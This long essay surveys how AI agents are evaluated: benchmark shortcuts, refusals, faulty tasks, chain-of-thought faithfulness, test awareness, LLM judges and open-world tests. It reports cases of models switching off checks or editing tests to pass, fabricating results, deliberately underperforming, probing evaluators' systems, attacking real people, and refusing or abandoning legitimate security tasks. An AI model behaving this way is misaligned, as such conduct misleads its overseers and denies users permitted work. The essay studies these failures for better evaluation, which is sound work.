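A *shortcut* is a way to satisfy the grader without doing the intended task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old transcripts for successful shortcuts. People confirmed each case, but the judges may have missed others, so the reported shares are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of all runs |
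|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Disabling a server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These are shares of all runs, so they convert directly into points of score. If every SWE-bench Verified run that used a shortcut would otherwise have failed, shortcuts added about 0.3 points to the average. But the shortcuts were concentrated in a few models. All five passes without a real fix came from o4-mini, and they account for one point of its score on 498 tasks. In one of them, a check inside the program failed under certain conditions, and o4-mini switched it off instead of correcting the cause. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known security flaw, several models found the same loopholes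 in the same few tasks.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, including failed ones, so the two rates can't be compared directly. If agents had solved a fifth of the tasks, CAISI's figure would be 1.5% of successes. The audit also counted overwritten tests and may have covered different models.

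CAISI also looked for agents that copied fixes from a project's history, a loophole that other users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes but never at the fix for its own task. Because the benchmark's maintainers publish transcripts of leaderboard entries, outsiders could check how much the loophole had affected earlier results.

Some agents make up answers. On CORE-Bench, agents are meant to run a paper's code and report the output. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and wrote invented values into the code, while o4-mini guessed results from prior knowledge of the methods. Kapoor and colleagues also found agents hard-coding plausible answers on SciCode.

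Other agents try to tamper with the grading. According to CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, METR saw models change tests or scoring code, often successfully. All five models that CAISI ran on SWE-bench Verified edited test files at some point, but gained nothing because the benchmark restores those files before grading.

Failed attempts like these are far more common than successful ones. They don't change the score, but they may matter more to a safety evaluator than the score does. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes attempted forbidden shortcuts in hacking tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In one test, which was impossible because staff had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and this set off a security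 alert. The attempt failed, so a table of results would have shown the same 0 as for any other failure.

Transcripts can also reveal flaws in the test setup when the agent has done nothing wrong. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models on τ-bench's airline tasks with the benchmark's official "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the model some worked examples. Reviewing the transcripts with Docent, they found that these examples included real test tasks, a problem that plausible scores would have given them no reason to look for. They threw out every result from that scaffold.

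### Scores that are too low

Transcripts also show agents failing for reasons that have little to do with ability. Transluce used Docent on runs of InterCode, a common benchmark for assessing hacking risk, and noticed that GPT-4o kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised its solve rate from 68.6% to 78%, a gain equal to about 30% of the tasks it had been failing. This is better evidence than a risk ratio because Transluce changed the suspected cause and ran the test again.

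Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed runs on SciCode and CORE-Bench, and in a larger share on AssistantBench. Removing these obstacles would not make all of those runs succeed. On SciCode, 28% of successful runs also encountered one, and an agent that gets past a missing file can still fail at the next step.

Refusals can lower a score even more. In 2025, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. Staff plotted the transcripts' lengths and noticed that about 30% of those from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these runs, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered its apology in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Another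 model, B5, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning that the request violated the developer's usage policy.

How much the refusals lowered the scores depends on how they were spread across tasks. UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. If B4 had refused 30% of the time at random, the chance of ten refusals on one task would be $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, and the score would hardly have changed. But the refusals seem to have clustered. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 almost never ran a command or program. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve tasks it hadn't attempted.

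Other models gave up more gradually. Model A1 ended one attempt with a long resignation letter that began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". In between 20% and 60% of their messages on unsolved tasks, three models from the other developer declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do. UK AISI suspects that different prompts would have kept some of the models working, but didn't test this.

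Whether to count refusals as failures depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an agent for legitimate security work should count them, because it will meet the same refusals. Someone estimating what a criminal could do with the model should try to stop the model from refusing, as a criminal would.

Instructions and graders can be at fault too. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the necessary information. Agents that don't know the answer are also supposed to leave the reply blank, but the scaffold's instructions were to reply and mark the failure separately. As a result, some explanations of why the agent couldn't answer were graded as wrong answers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two scoring faults that affected leading models. A bug in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate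 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and overly narrow ranges for numerical answers on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Harm that the score leaves out

The airline runs on τ-bench contain some expensive mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded a customer $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The benchmark bases its score on the final state of the airline's database, so it should give such runs a 0, the same score as an agent that does nothing. These runs show that agents can make such mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they used the scaffold with the leaked examples.

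Other violations occur in runs that pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined τ-bench runs scored as successes and found that between 27% and 78% of them contained a hidden violation of the proper procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives examples of such violations, such as skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication and still arriving at the right final state. An airline agent that never checks whether a customer qualifies for a refund will be right whenever the customer does qualify, so the omission will lower its score only if a test case includes a customer who doesn't.

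The range from 27% to 78% is very wide, and many of the violations may have been harmless, since the framework also counts faults in how agents dealt with the customer. But even at the lower figure, more than a quarter of the passes would have failed under a grader that also checked procedure.

### The case of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, using 13 models and 50 tasks. Agents have to follow the airline's written policy while dealing with a simulated customer. The score was pass^5.

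The researchers suspected that the benchmark was failing agents that had behaved correctly. They first looked for tasks with success rates below 5%, and for tasks on which the stronger agents did relatively worse. From these they developed a rubric for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to apply as judges. For a failed run, the judge decided whether the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer. If the agent had, the judge looked for a fault in the task that would explain the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

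Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, which in one case led the simulated customer to confuse the directions of a flight. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a passenger whose date of birth differed between the records and the answer key. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half.

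The two averages also determine how the agents had done on the tasks that the researchers removed:

$$\frac{50 \times 20.8\% - 25 \times 40.0\%}{25} = 1.6\%$$

Before the correction, the average agent reliably solved 10.4 of 50 tasks. Afterwards, it reliably solved 10.0 of 25. The agents' behavior had not changed, but the average score nearly doubled because the number of tasks was halved.

Removing the faulty tasks is still right if the aim is to measure agents on fair ones. A task whose answer key contradicts the policy doesn't measure whether an agent can follow the policy, and 40.0% is a better estimate than 20.8% of how reliably these agents handle tasks like the remaining 25. But calling the difference hidden ability assumes that the agents would have done about as well on the other 25 if those had been repaired. The average over all 50 tasks could then have been anywhere from 20%,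 if the agents failed every repaired task, to 70%, if they passed them all, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

The way the review started adds to the doubt. Deleting the tasks with the lowest scores raises an average whether or not those tasks are faulty. The manual check guards against this, and so does a separate review by researchers at Amazon, who flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the same 25. The two groups agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, a kappa of 0.64. So most of the faults are probably real, but a few of the deleted tasks may have been fair and merely hard. (The LLM judges alone would have deleted more, since GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33.)

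The rubric also let judges raise the score but not lower it. Its first instruction was to stop if the benchmark had marked the run as a pass, so the judges never looked for passes that should have been failures. Cao and colleagues looked for such passes on τ-bench and found many. A review that covered both kinds of error might have raised the score much less.

Repairing faulty tasks is more informative than deleting them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version. Across 19 agents, scores rose by at most 12 points, whereas an agent that went from failing all 28 tasks to passing them all would have gained 31. The defects had hidden some ability, but fixing them barely changed the agents' ranking (rank correlation 0.958), so they made little difference to anyone who only wanted to know which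 agent was best.

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score on the remaining tasks would carry over to real customer service, where customers argue. In 13 of the 25 tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for an exception to the policy. They used an LLM judge to find conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often.

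An improper refund normally fails the task, so the benchmark was probably already counting many of these violations. But its scores couldn't show that one model's failures came from giving in to pressure much more often than the other's. The models' performance would differ more at an airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones. The size of the difference in how often they gave in is uncertain, however, because five runs of each task gave only 65 conversations per model. A ratio of four could mean 16 violations against 4, which would be hard to explain by chance, or 4 against 1, which could be chance.

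### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Many of these faults look like ordinary mistakes in building a test. A benchmark's makers could find some missing packages by running their own solutions, and could check the answer key against the policy before testing any model. Buchanan and colleagues found many of Terminal-Bench's defects with automatic checks and an LLM judge. This might suggest that evaluators should build benchmarks properly instead of reading transcripts.

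Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks become longer and agents more capable. CAISI's experience supports their point. Agents found a Cybench answer in a configuration file, which is how CAISI learned it was there. The transcripts also showed that CAISI's rules were unclear. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any further information about a flaw, although human researchers would often download and study the program's source code. After CAISI rewrote the rules, its judges raised fewer false alarms.

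Transcript review therefore helps to build better benchmarks, which were meant to replace it. Each repair to a benchmark probably reduces the time spent reading transcripts in the next evaluation, but some reading will still be necessary because a new model may find a loophole that older ones missed.

### Does it matter how an agent succeeds?

Another objection is that an agent shows ability when it finds an unexpected route to the right result, and evaluators should not prescribe the route. They can test separately for damaging actions or other dangers.

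Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses an evaluation with real use. A benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment. An agent that copied a fix from a project's later history has shown some skill, but it couldn't use that method on a bug a company hasn't fixed yet.

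The objection also treats the grader's verdict as the outcome. When o4-mini switched off the failing check, the tests passed but the bug remained, so the outcome would have been bad for anyone who used the program. In such cases, reading the transcript can show what the outcome was. The objection is more convincing when the result is correct and the agent did no harm in reaching it. For example, a customer who receives the right refund has little reason to care that the agent needed three tries to find the booking.

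Separate safety tests would help with dangers that someone has already thought of. UK AISI had not planned to test whether a model would try to reach the institute's evaluation systems from an outside service. It learned that a model had tried this from a security alert during a test of something else.

Some leaderboards now check how a run passed. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript for every passing run, and a run that passed by a shortcut, such as finding the solution online, scores 0.

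## What transcripts cannot show

The transcript records an agent's searches, so Terminal-Bench can disqualify a run in which the agent looked up the answer. It is harder to establish why the agent searched. The scaffold logs each tool call and its output as they happen, so this part of the transcript is good evidence of what the agent did. But the model writes the reasoning text, often called its *chain of thought*, and may leave out whatever caused the next step.

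For the newline bug, a logged command and its output would show that an agent ran Django's tests. If the agent then wrote that the `$` must be at fault, a reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether it had worked this out from the code or remembered the official fix.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Reasoning text is *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines the term. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually plant a possible cause and see whether the text mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning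 acknowledges the hint:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Runs in which the answer stayed the same don't count, since the hint may have had no effect on them.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers modestly raised the rate of acknowledgment, then stopped helping. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than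 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only the remaining cases to three LLM judges, gave 82.6% for the same runs. The two methods differed much more on some hints.

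| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data marks this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The results can differ because a model can mention the opinion, then present the answer as its own work. The ranking of models also depends on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first by keywords and seventh by Claude's verdicts.

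Some of the silent cases may not be unfaithful, because Young ran each question only once without a hint and an answer can change for unrelated reasons. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed 3% of answers. If as many answers changed by coincidence under the "chose this answer before" hint, that hint's rate would rise from 35.5% to about 50%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly, since a model is unlikely to give one particular wrong answer by chance.

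DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's definition of acknowledgement was broader, so the higher score isn't evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

The test is also narrow because, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, it plants one known cue and measures one expected reaction. Models can give unfaithful reasoning without any cue, for example by arguing "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X. But reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, according to research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, whereas an agent planning a long repair probably depends more on its notes. This would be less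 reassuring if models did more of their reasoning outside the text, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly does (Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes the report).

An admission in the model's reasoning is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a leaked answer influenced a run, and the reasoning doesn't mention one. The chance falls to 7% if the model acknowledges such influences 70% of the time, but only to 16% if it acknowledges them 25% of the time.

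### Who can read the reasoning

Outsiders can read the full reasoning of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google conceal the full reasoning of their leading models, according to research that Schneier quotes in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026). The blogger patrick found that Anthropic provides a summary and that customers need an enterprise agreement for the full text (*The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, 2026). The session files that Claude Code had saved on his computer contained an encrypted block where he expected the reasoning.

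OpenAI tightened its protections in November 2026 to stop other companies from training models on its models' reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports the company's evidence that models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. O'Shei objects that users need the reasoning text to notice when an agent is going wrong. Both concerns seem justified, because the same detail helps reviewers and competitors. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access, which would meet reviewers' need without publishing the text.

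Final answers are a poor substitute for the reasoning text. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. A summary of the reasoning might also leave out the hint, and most outsiders can't check it against the original.

### Models that recognise a test

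Even complete and faithful reasoning describes only the run under review. *Test awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is probably evaluating it. It can weaken the evidence from both benchmarks and transcripts, because a model's behaviour in a test it recognises may not carry over to ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

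A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort its score in either direction. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. A benchmark would record this as inability. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, which a benchmark would record as an ordinary success.

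A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for cases in which this awareness shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Outsiders are less able to find this out. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a ready-made scanner for test awareness, but a scanner that reads transcripts can find only awareness that the model puts into words.

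If a reviewer finds no bad behaviour in 1,000 transcripts that resemble ordinary use, the true rate is very likely below 0.3%. But if the model identified 960 of them as possible tests, and behaves differently when it does so, only the other 40 show how it behaves in ordinary use. Forty clean transcripts can't rule out a rate of 7%. This is the worst case, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it identifies a possible test.

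Bad behaviour in a suspected test is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A belief that nobody would be hurt may therefore not have caused the behaviour. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

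Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Rare behaviour in many transcripts

The behaviour that worries safety evaluators most is often rare. If it occurs in 1% of transcripts, the chance that a person who reads 50 of them sees no case is

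$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

She would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) needed 8 to 12 minutes per transcript, and at that rate the reading would take her more than a week of full-time work.

An LLM judge can read far more, but most of its flags may be wrong. Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain the behaviour, and a judge that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 90 real cases and 495 others, so the share of its flags that are right is

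$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

The judge is still useful, because a person can check 585 flags in about 100 hours, while reading all 10,000 transcripts would take nearly 1,700. The ten missed cases are a bigger problem, because they are scattered among 9,415 unflagged transcripts and a person would have to read about 940 of those to find one.

The flags are also a poor basis for estimating how common the behaviour is. The correction formula for grading errors recovers the true rate of 1% from the 5.85% of transcripts flagged, but only if the evaluator uses the exact false-alarm rate. An evaluator who put that rate at 4% instead of 5% would estimate that the behaviour occurs in 2.2% of transcripts, more than twice the true rate.

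UK AISI estimated how many cases of cheating its own monitor missed by running it on examples that people had found by hand. This takes much less work than reading unflagged transcripts, but it probably overestimates the share of cases the monitor catches, because people are likely to find the obvious ones. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Reviewers can also miss a case by searching the wrong transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems because a supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet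 access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by this search. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

### The stories readers build

Human reviewers make different mistakes from automated judges. A reviewer who knows that a run failed expects to find the error that caused it, and almost any long transcript contains something that looks like the cause.

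Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such explanations by experiment. They took 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and restarted the agent many times from points along each run. Let $V_t$ be the agent's chance of success if it continues from step $t$. The loss at that step is

$$\Delta_t = V_{t-1} - V_t$$

On a failed run, the losses in the agent's chance of success at each step add up to the chance it had at the start. The step with the largest loss is the most likely place where the run went wrong.

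Four OpenAI models read the same runs and labelled the first mistake. At 66% of the steps they chose, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, although this is a demanding standard when runs last about 60 steps. The experiment could also have missed small losses, because it used as few as 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step. Still, restarting the agent at a step the models had labelled didn't help, while restarting it at the point the measurements recommended raised its expected success from 44% to 57%.

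Two of the judges flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in. The agents in those runs may have made mistakes and recovered, so finding a mistake in a failed run doesn't by itself explain the failure. A software engineer who labelled some of the runs without knowing their outcomes flagged a mistake in only one of the 10 successes and found none in 7 of 30 failures. But when the researchers checked 10 of the steps this engineer had flagged, the agent's chance of success hadn't dropped at 5 of them. Hiding the outcome from readers seems worth doing, but it doesn't make them good at finding causes.

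Readers can also misread a model's reasoning text because it resembles a person thinking aloud. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the answer by removing each sentence in turn and having the model rewrite the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions with high agreement, the most popular answers were right only about 40% of the time.

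In one example, about a man's weekly sprints, the target sentence gave the length of each sprint. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that contained the length. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model first wrote about something else. The experiment therefore measured what influenced the wording of the next sentence in easy maths problems. Reviewers usually want to know what led to the final answer or action, and they may be better at judging that. But the result is a good reason to distrust a detailed account of a model's thinking based only on how the text reads.

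A vivid run can make it harder to tell why a model failed. During UK AISI's hacking tests, one model wrote a resignation letter that reads like despair. A reader could easily use it to explain the model's failures, though it is only one message from one attempt. The share of messages in which the models declared tasks impossible is better evidence of giving up, and interpreting it doesn't require any view about how a model feels.

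### How far reviewers agree

If two careful readers often disagree about a transcript, neither reader's label is a reliable standard for checking an LLM judge. People agree fairly often on whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students who watched agents operate phones agreed 88.4% of the time. Successes and failures were about equally common, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77.

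Questions about how an agent behaved are harder. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid reviewers read conversations between agents and answered yes-or-no questions about how one had influenced the other. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed 68% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. They agreed more often (76%) on whether an automatic scorer's findings were correct, but kappa fell to 0.14. That implies they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, which happens when both reviewers strongly favor the same verdict.

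Reviewers can agree closely because they started from the same draft labels. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two reviewers reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 when labelling coding agents' transcripts, but Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels, which both reviewers then checked and corrected. In *Beyond Final Answers*, people first labelled transcripts independently and then compared their labels with an LLM judge's. They agreed with the judge in 64.9% of cases in one group and 59.7% in another. The tasks were different, so the draft may not explain the whole difference in agreement, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label first is less likely to think of another.

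People can also agree on a wrong label, even about whether a run succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs from an existing human-labelled collection and judged that 8 of those labelled as successes were failures. In one, the agent had to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile one.

### The same problem one level up

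Kirgis and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal to review transcripts at scale. Such review relies on LLM judges with complicated rubrics, so it brings back the problems of automatic grading. Someone has to evaluate the judge, then the evaluation of the judge, and so on. Having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times while people refine the rubric can also be expensive. An evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra tasks or runs.

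Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model can be unreliable as an agent and still read transcripts competently. Looking for a specified behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This argument is convincing for behaviour that leaves a definite trace, such as opening a forbidden website. The judge needs a definition of opening the site, but it doesn't need the ability to do the agent's task.

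To decide whether τ-Bench had failed an airline agent unfairly, a language-model judge had to work out what the airline's policy required, which is most of the agent's job. Kirgis and colleagues compared the judges with their own manual review. GPT-5 had found 92% of the faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found 96%, but only 66% and 73% of the tasks they flagged, respectively, were faulty. The judges were accurate enough to produce a list for people to check, but not to replace that check.

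Explaining a failure is harder still. When three graduate students labelled how agents had failed in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, their labels matched the final ones 67.3% of the time on average. The best model's labels matched 16.5% of the time. Shen and colleagues' results also suggest that explaining failures is hard, and they show why adding judges may not help. Two GPT-6 models chose the same step in 52 of 57 runs, so one is hardly a second opinion on the other. One of them read 20 runs three times each and gave the same answer every time for 19 of them, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was right.

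Kirgis and colleagues argue that judging a transcript costs less than running the agent, because a judge reads each transcript only a few times while an agent has to process its growing context at every step. They also think that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than doing additional runs, though they don't measure this. Judging short texts is cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude assess all 10,276 cases, about half a cent each. But to control costs and length, Young cut the reasoning shown to the panel of three judges to 4,000 characters, although some models typically wrote several times that much. The judges could not have seen an acknowledgement that came after the cut.

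Paying people to check the judge will likely be the larger expense. How well they can settle a dispute depends on the label. They can inspect the database to see whether an agent deleted it. But to decide whether the agent gave up too early, they have only their own reading of the transcript, and a second reviewer may well read it differently.

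## Long real-world tasks and ways of combining methods

Disputes about a transcript are easier to settle when the run produces something outsiders can inspect, such as an app that Apple has accepted or a paper that experts have read. Kapoor and colleagues propose *open-world evaluations*, in which agents are given a few long tasks of this sort and each run is studied closely. They place these evaluations at the richest and most labour-intensive end of a scale of methods.

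| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmarks | MMLU | Mostly saturated, and unlike ordinary use |
| Open-ended chat benchmarks | WildBench | Only short conversations |
| Agent benchmarks scored by outcome | SWE-bench | Don't record how the agent succeeded |
| Agent benchmarks with transcript review | UK AISI's hacking tests | Predefined tasks in a sealed environment |
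| Open-world evaluations | Publishing an app | Hard to repeat or standardise |

Five loose criteria define the last level. The agent works in a real setting, on a task that would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation has only a few tasks, perhaps just one. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and evaluators judge the run mainly by reading its transcript in depth. An evaluation needn't meet all five criteria. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, even though Claude worked in a sealed environment.

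The reaction to the compiler, which cost about $20,000, shows why evaluators should state what they are measuring. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that when installed as supplied it failed on "hello world", the first program most beginners write. The project was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can deliver software other people can use.

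### An app for $1,000

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming simple because they were more interested in the rest of the job, which included Apple's forms, signing certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page and a review by people the agent couldn't control. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and told it that they were evaluating it. Test awareness matters less here than in a test of good behaviour, because an agent that gets an app published has shown it is able to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

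The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple then took ten days to approve it. The agent checked for news every five minutes, and these checks accounted for most of the total cost of about $1,000. Partway through, it changed how it worked and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers discovered only in a later round of review. People stepped in five times, but Kapoor and colleagues count only the intervention over the login details as avoidable. The other four arose from Apple's requirements or from faults in the setup, such as a scaffold crash.

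One success is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. A success on the only attempt would be surprising if the success rate were below 5%, but any rate from 5% to 100% is still plausible. For a spammer, 5% might be enough. At $25 an attempt, excluding the cost of waiting, that works out at $500 per published app. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. A company that wants an agent to handle its app releases needs to know whether the rate is 50% or 99%, which would take many more runs to find out.

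The method is also useless for comparing agents of similar strength, since two runs by the same agent may differ more than the agents do. No one can repeat the test exactly, because the web changes and later agents can read about earlier attempts. Apple's reviewers happened to raise no objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle any.

When a human helps a model with a task, it is harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model. In an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both failed and resorted to shortcuts when working alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance.

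### Research questions without published answers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports CRUX's second experiment, from July 2026, which failed. The experiment used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers or found them online. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its write-ups on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

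They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault by themselves, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas. But they dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

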